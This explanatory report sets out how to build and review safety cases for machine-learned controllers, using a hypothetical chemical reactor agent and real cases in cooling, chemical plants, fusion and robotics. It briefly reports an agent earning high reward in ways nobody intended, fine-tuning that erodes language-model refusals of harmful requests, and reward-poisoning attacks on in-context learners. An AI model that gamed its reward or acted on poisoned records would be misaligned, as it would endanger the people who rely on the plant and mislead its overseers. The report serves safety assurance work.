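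Their main reason is that tests alone support only modest claims. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. If engineers have also examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, another 10n hours without a failure are likely. Engineers can examine a pressure switch and a valve this closely, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an examination infeasible for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than a design that someone can explain.

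A guard can be given this trust only if it can recognise danger without machine learning. For a drone that must stay inside a permitted area, a conventional navigation system can check the boundary and take over. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard also has to recognise what is on the road. In 2018, an Uber test car first detected a pedestrian pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it never correctly predicted her path. The reactor is more like the drone, since a thermometer and a pressure gauge can detect most of the danger. But a guard also depends on what its designers know, and at T2 they did not know about the second reaction.

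The best-known method for the other approach is AMLAS, developed at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages: safety case scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers build part of the safety case at each stage, and if a model fails at a late stage, they go back to an earlier one.

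*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts the method to agents that learn by trial and error. These agents produce their own data as they act, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. The data stage therefore produces a training plan, a plan for the developers' own tests, and a verification plan that a separate team writes and withholds from the developers. That team looks for situations where the agent fails, including cases where it earns a high reward in a way nobody wanted.

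They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle:

| | Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 runs | Separate team, 500 random runs | Separate team, 250 runs starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No run above 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
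| Runs with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet every requirement when it started at random positions, but missed two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should revise their plans. A reviewer looking for defeaters would have objected sooner, because an average of 15.9 steps does not show that no run exceeded 20, and 602 successes in 1,000 runs give a 95% lower bound of only about 58% on the success rate. The method makes developers collect evidence in a sensible order, but someone still has to check that each piece supports its claim.

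For the reactor, the disagreement is about how much credit to give the agent. If a reviewer gives it none, the case has to assume that every batch crosses 140°C. To keep the first term of the risk within its share, the emergency cooling must then fail less than once in 20,000 crossings, which is twenty times stricter than the limit of 1 in 1,000 for safety integrity level 3. If the reviewer accepts a crossing rate of 1 in 100, the cooling may fail once in 200 crossings, a hundred times as often. That crossing rate is a modest claim about the agent, and 300 clean batches can support it.

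It is sensible to use AMLAS-style evidence for the crossing rate and rely on simple equipment for the rest of the protection. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this, as they describe a spectrum between the two perspectives and see merit in both. This division also suits an agent that changes. If an update makes the agent worse, the evidence for the crossing rate weakens, but the evidence for the emergency cooling still holds while the owner discovers the problem, provided the crossings are no harder to stop than those in the trials.

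### Signs of a weak case

The evidence in a weak safety case often comes from conditions that differ from those in the claim. The reactor's owner might cite cooling trials with a clean jacket, batches run by an earlier version of the agent, or a model's test results from another plant. Any of these could be relevant, but the case has to explain why the difference does not matter. A reviewer can check this by listing each test's conditions beside the operating conditions and asking about every mismatch.

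Promises to withdraw the agent may also be too vague to act on. A promise such as "The owner will suspend the agent if its performance degrades significantly" leaves the decision to people who will be under pressure to keep producing. A usable trigger specifies a measurement, a number, a person with the authority to act, and a system that takes over. For example, the shift supervisor might have to return the reactor to its conventional controller after three limit crossings in any 50 batches.

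The owner should also calculate what such a trigger can miss. Over one block of 50 batches, it would wrongly suspend an agent with the permitted crossing rate of 1% about 1.4% of the time. It would catch a rise to 10% about 89% of the time, but a rise to 2% only about 8% of the time. Detecting slow deterioration therefore requires another indicator, such as growing errors in the model's temperature forecasts. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect such problems after deployment, including changes in the data and unexpected behaviour.

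Some claims are so vague that no result could count against them. If the claim is that "the agent responds appropriately in all foreseeable conditions", the owner can always argue after an accident that the conditions were unforeseeable or that the response was appropriate given the readings. Test results could count against a more specific claim, such as that fewer than 1 batch in 100 crosses 140°C when the coolant is below a stated temperature. Before the tests begin, a reviewer can ask the owner which result would make them give up each claim. If the owner cannot name one, passing the tests adds nothing to the case.

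## Relying on a pre-trained domain model

A supplier offers the reactor's owner an agent that learned from the records of 15 other plants and has since run 40,000 batches there without a runaway. By the 3/p rule, that record supports an upper bound of about 1 in 13,000 per batch, which is better than the owner's target of 1 in 10,000. To use that record in a safety case, the owner has to argue that:

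1. The model learned how this kind of reactor behaves.
2. The data it learned from cover the conditions at this plant.
3. What it learned elsewhere also works on this plant's equipment.
4. Adapting it to this plant did not damage it.
5. Its first actions here are therefore already safe enough.

### Checking each step

To show that the model learned the domain, the supplier can test its forecasts at plants kept out of training. The forecasts must also respond correctly when a tester changes only the coolant setting, because a good fit to the logs is not enough.

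Coverage can fail even if every condition appears in the data, because some combinations may be rare or missing. Suppose a tenth of the batches had warm coolant, a tenth had a scaled jacket and a twentieth used reactive raw material. If these conditions were independent, all three would have occurred together in only about 20 of the 40,000 batches. If the 15 plants clean their jackets every spring, before the coolant warms up, the combination may never have occurred. An owner who cleans in autumn could face it every August. The supplier should therefore report how often conditions occurred together, as well as the range of each.

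Differences in equipment can make a previously safe habit dangerous. Suppose the point of no return in the supplier's plants is 135°C, as in the simplified reactor, and the agent has learned to hold batches there at 132°C for the best yield. If warmer coolant lowers the owner's point of no return to 130°C, holding the first batch at 132°C would make it too hot for the valve to control.

The 40,000 batches are also weaker evidence about a sixteenth plant than they seem. Batches at one plant share its equipment, staff and suppliers, so the number that matters here is 15. If the agent works at all 15, and they are a random sample of the plants that might buy it, the 95% upper bound on the share of plants where it would fail is

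1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

Lowering this to 1% would take about 300 plants. An owner can strengthen the case by measuring the properties that matter, such as the cooling power of the jacket, and showing that they fall within the range of the 15 plants.

Adaptation can make an agent worse in emergencies while barely changing its overall error rate. Suppose the supplier trains the agent further on 200 of the owner's batches, all uneventful, and its error rate in emergencies rises from 1% to 5%. If 1 decision in 100 concerns an emergency, this adds only 0.04 percentage points to the overall error rate. The supplier therefore needs to run the same emergency tests before and after adaptation and score them separately from other tests.

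Finally, "safe enough" has to be defined as a number. If the agent improves along the same 1/√n curve as the untrained learner, and the owner allows 0.01 expected runaways over the first 100 batches, the chance of a runaway on the first batch must be below about 1 in 1,850. Pre-training that cut this chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would be a large improvement, but the expected number of runaways would still be nearly twice the allowance.

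### "Proven in use" and Ariane 5

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning, when they wanted to reuse a component with a good record. IEC 61508, the general standard on which the process industry's IEC 61511 builds, lets a manufacturer claim that a component is "proven in use". The component must have a restricted and clearly specified function, and its documented history must show that dangerous faults are unlikely. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and the manufacturer must analyse any difference.

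A pressure switch suits such a claim because it has one function and engineers know which conditions affect it. A learned agent may respond to any combination of dozens of readings, so it is much harder to tell which differences between two plants matter. Retraining also produces a new version with no history of its own.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is the standard example of how reuse can go wrong. Its engineers had taken the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's motion, from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. Some 37 seconds into the flight, a value related to that speed became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit integer, and the unit shut down. The backup, which ran identical software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer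 treated the unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke up.

The official inquiry found that engineers had left this conversion unprotected because the value could not grow so large on Ariane 4. Nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory, and the calculation served no purpose on the new rocket after lift-off. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the fault, because they tested the software only at Ariane 4's speeds, but a ground test with the new trajectory could have. The reactor's owner can similarly test the agent on this plant's own logs, including those with the warmest coolant and most heavily scaled jacket, before the agent controls anything.

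### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016, Google's first AI cooling system recommended settings that data-centre operators applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system discarded any action in which it had low confidence. A local controller then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could take over at any time, and the plant automatically returned to a neutral state if the limits were violated.

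Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which sacrificed some energy savings. Savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, as the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The limits made it acceptable to put the system into service well before it reached its best performance.

Two of Google's claims about its data-centre cooling system have met with doubt. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts criticism that the 2016 figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy lacked peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues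 at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, describes its reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

They applied it to the cooling plants of a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They had no accurate simulator and less than a year of logs from the conventional controller. That controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied many of its settings, so a model trained on its logs often predicted from the plant's state alone, without using the actions, even though its prediction error looked good.

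The engineers found the problem by checking the model's predictions against known relationships. For example, running two chillers when one is enough should raise the predicted energy use, but in early versions the prediction did not change. They removed inputs that interfered with the model's predictions, and eventually trained it only on data from the agent's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

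The agent had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on predicted measurements such as water temperature. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run. The agent explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, but only among actions that passed the constraints. If it broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, the old controller took over until a person switched the agent back on. In three-month trials that alternated daily between the two controllers, the agent used 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept within the limits on measurements about as often as the old controller, which also broke them sometimes.

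The limits did more than pre-training to keep early errors small in these buildings, and the likely result of a mistake was a warm room. One of the agent's successes shows how hard it is to transfer learned behavior between sites. The agent learned that a chiller's thermometer read 2°F too high, so it set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the permitted maximum of 45°F. At a building with an accurate thermometer, the same setting would produce 47°F water, which is above the limit.

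Later results are better, but still specific to the sites tested. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violation of safety or operating limits. Even if every hour were independent, 2,000 hours without a violation could not rule out a rate of about one a month at 95% confidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that first learned to imitate existing control and then had a separate step correct its actions. This reduced overheating far more than penalties in the reward did. The review also concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published savings may be a poor guide to operators'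 own facilities.

Building controllers that work in new buildings remains an open problem. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* that most controllers work well only in the building they were developed for. Their contest, which runs until January 2027, gives entrants six simulated buildings for training and scores them on six others, in five climates absent from the training data. None of the four hand-written controllers that the organisers supply for comparison is best everywhere. A controller that did well in all six test buildings could still, at 95% confidence, do badly in up to 39% of similar buildings.

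### A chemical plant in Japan

The real case closest to the reactor is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant, formerly owned by JSR, now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the agent, reports that the agent learned in a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. The engineers then checked the agent's choices against past records, including records of faults, and asked experienced operators to judge its instructions on live data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators reviewed each recommendation for six months and entered the accepted settings themselves.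 The agent began controlling the valves directly only after those six months. It ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or a substandard product. Fixed rules limited its actions, and the plant's alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) stayed active.

ENEOS formally adopted the agent after nearly a year of tests, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the agent used 40% less steam than manual control. In 2026, an ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's user conference that the agent had run for more than four years without a problem related to the model. These are the companies' own accounts, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article.

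The training and the limits probably both helped, but we cannot separate their effects using the companies' accounts. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months would produce about 17,500 recommendations. The share that operators rejected, and what would have happened had they accepted those recommendations, would be direct evidence of how good the agent was at the start, but the accounts do not give that share. Operators' judgement is also an imperfect measure. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes staff who, during the 35 days, took calls from operators asking whether to stop the agent, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

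The record also shows why a proven-in-use claim must identify the model version. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The later customer story reports that a new, more stable version started after the shutdown, in April 2022. Both may be true, but the 35 days cover only the earlier version. If one version had then run for four full years, its roughly 35,000 hours without a model-related problem would support an upper bound of about 1 in 12,000 per hour on the rate of such problems at that column.

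Yokogawa has since moved to a larger site. In October 2025, it announced that several agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Engineers again trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

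### Plasma control in fusion machines

Safety depends more on pre-training in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma hot enough for fusion. The controller adjusts the magnets thousands of times a second, so no operator can approve each action. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network trained entirely in simulation had controlled the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. It held the plasma in several shapes without further learning on the machine.

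*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to a larger tokamak in San Diego. Each simulated run began with different plasma temperatures and a different level of impurities. According to the paper, the agent is robust within the range of this variation, and its control becomes less precise outside it. The reactor's owner could likewise use the agent only within the range of coolant temperatures and batch sizes covered in simulation.

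The method has since spread. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work on DIII-D, the Chinese machines EAST and HL-3, and South Korea's KSTAR. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise control of the plasma's shape in new experiments at TCV, but leaves routine operation to future work.

These experiments are the best evidence that training in simulation can produce competent actions from the start. They are weaker evidence about rare accidents, because the machines are research devices and separate systems protect the magnets and the vessel. Operators expect to lose control of some plasmas and can then run another experiment, which they could not do after a reactor burst.

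### Robots in new homes, and the effects of fine-tuning

A robot foundation model learns from many robots and tasks so that it can work in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, which included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in roughly 100 homes. Performance in new homes improved as the number of training homes grew, until it was close to that of a model that had also trained in the test homes. This suggests that the number of sites matters as well as the amount of data. But the tests measured progress on household chores, which a robot can finish after several clumsy attempts.

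The Veo study found that unfamiliar objects remain difficult, and Zhao and colleagues found the same of failed grasps when they tested pre-trained world models. Broad training can therefore give a robot useful skills in a new place without teaching it to predict the consequences of its mistakes.

Further training on a site's own data (fine-tuning) may fill some of these gaps, but it can also remove safe behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from language models. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models that had all received the same safety training after pre-training. They fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The success rate rose by 11.58 percentage points for an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights.

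A model pre-trained with safety material from the beginning kept most of its safe behaviour but was less capable. Shang and colleagues used it as a teacher to correct the ordinary model's own answers. After the same mathematics training, harmful requests to the ordinary model succeeded only 5 percentage points more often than before, and the model remained much more capable than its teacher.

These figures make it unsafe to assume that harmless training data preserve safe behaviour. They do not predict what fine-tuning would do to a reactor agent, because refusing a harmful request is very different from opening a coolant valve. But two hundred uneventful batches might teach the agent that the temperature always comes down by itself. This risk is another reason to leave the most important responses to a separate emergency system.

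### When one dataset trains the agent and its test

Suppose the supplier also built a simulator from the 15 plants' logs, and the agent completed 100,000 simulated batches without a runaway. If the logs stop just below the temperature at which a second reaction starts, as T2's test records did, the agent may let the vessel get that hot, and the simulator will not predict the reaction.

Wang and colleagues stress that the value of a simulated test depends on how independent the simulator is of the agent and whether the simulator covers the conditions of use. They add that an agent trained on a world model's predictions can keep that model's biases after it stops using the model. If the same model then scores the agent's test, it will count those biases as correct.

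Imagine that an independent simulator exposes 90% of dangerous faults, so that an unsafe agent has a 10% chance of passing. Now suppose that half of all such faults come from gaps in the shared data, which a simulator trained on the same data cannot expose. The chance that an unsafe agent passes becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%

Running more simulated batches does not help with the faults that the simulator cannot represent.

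Holding back some of the batches doesn't solve this either, because they come from the same plants as the rest and have the same gaps. Holding back whole plants is better. The Smart Buildings contest hides its test buildings from entrants so they can't memorise the answers, but the same program generates the training and test buildings. If the program leaves out a fault that real cooling equipment suffers, every entrant can miss it and still score well. Goldfeder and colleagues plan to try the winning controllers in real buildings afterwards.

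The reactor's owner could ask a different team to build a test simulator from the energy balance and calorimeter data, without the supplier's logs. Even then, both teams might rely on the same published chemistry. Robot developers have a similar problem because many of their models learn from the same public collections of recordings. Some real tests are therefore necessary, and should include conditions that the shared data lack.

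### A main claim or a supervised start

Pre-training is strongest as the main evidence for safety when the new site differs little from the old ones. If a sixteenth plant has the same vessel, recipe and instruments, its cooling power falls within the measured range, and the model's weights stay fixed, the 40,000 batches are close to ordinary proven-in-use evidence. In Bayesian terms, they justify high confidence before the first batch at the new plant. Rejecting them would hold the agent to a stricter standard than a conventional controller, which also enters service based on design work and experience elsewhere. In a tokamak, humans cannot approve each step, so the controller has to be competent from its first action.

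Others would use pre-training only to justify a supervised start. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid cooling in data centres, sets out such a plan. After training in simulation, an agent would move to a small physical test rig, then calculate actions in a real data centre without carrying them out, and finally take supervised control of non-critical equipment. The main argument for this caution is that people can't measure a difference between sites if they haven't thought of it. For example, Ariane 5's engineers had a component with an excellent record and did not realise that the rocket's trajectory affected it.

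For the reactor, a supervised start is a small burden compared with what it protects. If the emergency cooling fails at most once in 200 crossings of 140°C, and every runaway must cross that limit first, the agent's permitted first-batch chance of a runaway, 1 in 1,850, corresponds to a crossing in about 1 in 9 batches. Twenty-seven supervised batches without a crossing would support a rate that low, and would take nine weeks at T2's pace. The safety case still needs 300 such batches to support its claim of 1 crossing in 100. The supplier's record is a good reason to expect the agent to pass, and to let it try, but the owner should rely on that record for the main claim only if the plant closely matches those in the record.

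### What to ask the supplier for

A reviewer can test most of the transfer argument by asking for specific records:

| Request | Answer that should worry the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Batches, mishaps and near misses at each plant, with the agent version in control | One total for all plants, or a record that human operators produced |
| The range of each condition in the training data, and how often conditions occurred together | "Broad coverage", without figures |
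| Results at plants the supplier kept out of training | Results on random batches from the training plants |
| Forecasts when a tester changes one action and nothing else | An average prediction error |
| Emergency tests before and after adaptation to the site | Tests of the original version only |
| The source of the data behind every simulator used as evidence | The same logs that trained the agent |
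| The number of times operators overrode the agent, and why | Savings and hours of operation, but no overrides |
| Notice of every update, and the right to refuse it | Automatic updates |

Some suppliers will treat their training data as a trade secret. An independent assessor could examine the data in confidence and report only its ranges and gaps. If the supplier refuses that too, the owner can still try the agent under supervision, but should not use its record elsewhere as evidence in the safety case.

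## Relying on in-context learning

The reactor's owner can also adapt the supplier's agent by in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds the records of the plant's last 50 batches to the input. A copy with the same weights but another plant's records may choose a different coolant flow in the same situation, so an assessor cannot tell from the weights alone what the agent will do.

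### How a network learns with fixed weights

Engineers first have to train the network to use such records. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced one method, in which engineers run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and keep the full history of each run, from the poor first attempts to the competent last ones. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from everything before it. Because the actions improve over each history, the transformer can predict the next one accurately only by producing a slightly better policy than the one in its input. On a new task, the transformer continues to improve as its own history grows. In the original experiments, it needed less data than the algorithm it had copied.

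*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer, a network trained to predict the best action in a given situation from some records of the task. Training does not require histories of gradual improvement, but someone must know the best action for every training task. For the reactor, engineers could simulate thousands of vessels with different jackets and raw materials and calculate the best coolant schedule for each.

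Many researchers interpret the result as Bayesian updating over the tasks seen in training. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes three implicit steps. The network works out how probable each training task is, given the records. It draws one task at random according to those probabilities, then takes the action that would be best for that task. The first step follows Bayes' rule:

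P(task | records) ∝ P(records | task) × P(task)

Suppose 90% of the training reactors had clean cooling jackets and 10% had jackets scaled with minerals. In the simplified reactor, opening the valve fully at 125°C cools the mixture to 123°C in five minutes if the jacket is clean, but only to 124°C if it is scaled. The thermometer is imperfect, so the probability of a 124°C reading is 60% with a scaled jacket and 10% with a clean one. One such reading raises the probability of a scaled jacket from 10% to 40%, a second raises it to 80%, and a third to 96%. The agent can then keep the mixture below 130°C, the point of no return for a scaled jacket, instead of 135°C.

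### Where the Bayesian reading fails

The theory in *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which covers both training methods, assumes that tasks come from a known kind of distribution, the prior. If no training reactor had a second reaction like the one at T2 Laboratories, the prior probability of such a reactor is zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the records contain. A real network will still produce an action for such a reactor, but the theory gives no reason to expect the action to be good.

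Including the hazard in training may not be enough. Suppose 1% of the training reactors had a second reaction that starts at 150°C, and all 50 batches from this site stayed below 140°C. Those records are equally likely whether or not this site's reactor has the second reaction, so the probability that it does remains at 1%, and another 5,000 batches below 140°C would not change it.

The random draw is also a poor way to handle danger. With a 1% probability of a second reaction, the agent acts as if there were none 99% of the time. If the best schedule for an ordinary reactor runs hot enough to start the second reaction, the chance of a runaway in the first batch is

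0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 1%

which is about a hundred times the owner's target. An agent that updates its beliefs perfectly can still be reckless, because the method weighs how likely each reactor is and ignores how bad a mistake would be.

Real models may not update this way. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for a property that Bayesian learners must have when the order of the data carries no information. A learner's present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation. For example, if a model puts the chance of crossing the temperature limit at 2%, and would raise it to 10% after seeing one crossing, it must lower it to about 1.84% after a batch without one. Falck and colleagues found violations of this property, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more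 data as Bayesian learning requires. Their result applies most directly to an agent built on a language model. A transformer trained only on reactor histories would need its own test.

### What 50 batches can teach

In-context learning works best in cases like the scaled jacket. None of the 50 batches has to go wrong, because the agent learned in training that slow cooling goes with a lower point of no return. It can correct its settings before its first batch. The records may also show a danger directly, for example if an operator once let the mixture reach 134°C and barely managed to cool it.

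If the second reaction appears in neither the agent's training nor the records, the agent can discover it only by letting a batch get hot enough to start it. In-context learning avoids an early error only if the information is already available from someone else's error, real or simulated.

Fifty batches are unlikely to include a runaway or even a batch that crosses 140°C. If 1 batch in 100 crosses 140°C, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 will. If 1 in 10,000 runs away, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the 50 will. The agent must therefore learn about runaways almost entirely in training, and the site's records mainly help it recognise which reactors from its training the site's reactor resembles.

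A cautious learner can do less harm while discovering the consequences of its actions. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), a hand-designed teacher generated the training histories. For simulated running robots with a hidden speed limit, the teacher raised the speed in small steps until it first exceeded the limit, then returned to the last speed within it. A reactor agent could learn the effect of a small cut in coolant this way, but not the point of no return, because a step beyond that point may destroy the vessel.

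### Violations while the agent learns

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem formally. The weights are fixed, the task is new, and the agent must earn as much reward as it can over K episodes while meeting a cost limit δ in every one:

expected cost of episode k ≤ δ, for every k from 1 to K

This is stricter than a limit on the average over all episodes, which would let good later episodes offset bad early ones. But it still limits only the expected cost, so it allows an occasional very bad outcome.

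In one of their tests, an agent called SCARED crossed a 9-by-9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles to find a hidden goal. It could sense only its own position, and each step onto an obstacle counted as a collision. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge in the tests. SCARED learned where the obstacles were from its earlier collisions. As its history grew, it collided less and earned more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within the collision limit. That limit was between 1 and 10 per episode, so an agent that fully succeeds on this test can still make the kind of error that the reactor's owner needs to prevent.

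Moeini and colleagues also trained a transformer by algorithm distillation on the histories of a safe learning algorithm, but it did worse. On a simulated four-legged robot, its costs rose and its rewards fell as it gained experience.

The November 2026 work by Kwon and colleagues improved that method and counted how often each agent exceeded its budget, which earlier evaluations had not reported. With the new teacher's histories, the distilled agent overspent in 12% to 36% of episodes, depending on the task. The researchers then added a penalty λ that makes an action less likely the higher its predicted cost:

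new probability ∝ original probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost)

After each episode, λ rises if the agent overspent and falls if it underspent:

new λ = old λ + step size × (episode cost − budget) / largest budget

The penalty cannot fall below zero or rise above a preset maximum. With this penalty, overspending ranged from 14% to 18%. It was more frequent in the first episode than afterwards in all five tasks. This is expected from the formula, because the penalty starts at zero, has no effect in the first episode, and grows only after the agent has overspent. If a runaway were the only event counted as a cost, the agent would have to cause one before the penalty made it more careful.

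The average cost also did not reveal some violations. On one running robot, the penalty lowered the mean cost slightly, but the agent exceeded its budget in 16% of episodes, compared with 12% for the distilled agent without the penalty. The teacher also exceeded its budget in 5% to 33% of episodes, depending on the task and on how skilled a version the researchers used. In navigation tasks, it avoided a hazard only after incurring a cost there.

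*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tests a learned shield. The shield estimates how much cost each proposed action will lead to over the rest of the episode and makes an action less likely if that estimate exceeds the remaining budget. It lowered costs throughout in three of five tasks but raised them at first in the two navigation tasks.

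| Experiment | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost penalty, five simulated tasks (Kwon and colleagues) | Overspending most frequent in the first episode | 14% to 18% of episodes over budget, averaged over the whole run |
| Learned shield, simulated wheeled car (Kwon and colleagues) | Higher cost than without the shield in the first episode | 20% lower cost on average from the second episode |
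| Learned shield, simulated point robot (same work) | Higher cost than without the shield in the first two episodes | 25% lower cost on average from the third episode |
| Real two-legged robot without ankle motors (Liu and colleagues) | Failed its first trial | Walked stably on its third |

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) describe the robot in the last row in *LocoFormer*. They trained one controller in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, then ran it on real robots it had never controlled. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight, and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds. The two-legged robot fell before it could adapt, but the controller kept the failed attempt in its memory and used it in the next one.

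In their simulated tests, broad training alone let the controller cover an average of 96% of the distance to a target on its first attempt with ten unfamiliar robot designs. After five seconds of practice, it covered 98%, compared with 99% for a controller trained on the particular robot. The hardest design improved most, from 87% to 96%. In-context learning thus helped most when training had left the controller poorly prepared, which is also when its first attempts were worst. Poor first attempts are tolerable for a research robot because it can usually get up after a fall, and its designers can repair it if it breaks.

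### Learning the physics without acting

A network can also use the records to forecast what the reactor will do, while something else chooses the action. System identification is the task of working out a system's behaviour from its inputs and outputs. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) simulates many systems drawn at random from one class and records two sequences from each. The network reads the whole first sequence. It then receives the start of the second and the rest of its inputs, and predicts the rest of its outputs.

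For the reactor, the first sequence would be the coolant flows and temperatures of past batches. The second would be the current batch so far, followed by a proposed coolant schedule. The network in *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (2026) gives a mean and a standard deviation for each future step, so its forecast for an hour ahead might be 128°C with a standard deviation of 2°C.

This is a safer use of in-context learning, because engineers can compare the forecasts with held-out batches before anything acts on them. But the reactor must still belong to the class of systems the model was trained on. The mathematical guarantees are also limited. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves an error bound for a simplified multi-layer transformer on linear systems, and shows that a broad class of single-layer versions cannot learn these systems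 properly. A real runaway, however, is strongly nonlinear, because the reaction speeds up faster and faster as the temperature rises.

### Hazards of keeping knowledge in the input

The order of the records can change the agent's behaviour. Algorithm distillation trains a network on histories in which performance improves over time. If the plant's database exports the newest batches first, steady improvement looks like steady decline, a pattern absent from the network's training data. An agent built on a language model may also respond to wording, choosing different coolant settings for "valve slow to respond" and "valve sticking". An assessor can test for both problems by shuffling or rephrasing the same 50 records and counting how often the chosen setting changes. If the true order matters, as it does when scale is building up, the assessor should change only the wording and format.

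The input may also be too short to hold all the records. At 96 steps per batch, 50 batches take 4,800 steps. Kwon and colleagues gave their distilled agents at most 500 steps of input, or about five batches. The robot controller's memory holds at most 896 steps. That is 18 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second, and would be about nine batches for the reactor. If a near miss drops out of the input, the agent may repeat the action that caused it. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) warns of inconsistent or poor decisions where distant history matters.

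Longer inputs do not always help. Moeini and colleagues found that SCARED did better with a longer history, while the agent trained by algorithm distillation did worse. Engineers can instead compress old records or keep every near miss permanently, but both choices affect what the agent infers. For example, if half the records in the input are near misses, the agent will infer that an ordinary plant is very dangerous.

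False records are harder to detect than missing ones. If a thermometer reads 5°C too low for 50 batches, the cooling looks better than it is, and an agent that trusts those records will run the next batch too hot. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) falsified a large share of the rewards that a decision-pretrained transformer received. Its choices became much worse, and deliberately misleading errors did more harm than random ones. Training on falsified records restored most of the performance lost to deliberate errors. But in the simplest test it gave no improvement against random errors, and a faulty sensor's errors are likely to be more like random ones than deliberate ones. The owner therefore needs to check the instruments and restrict who can edit the log, because edits can change how the plant runs.

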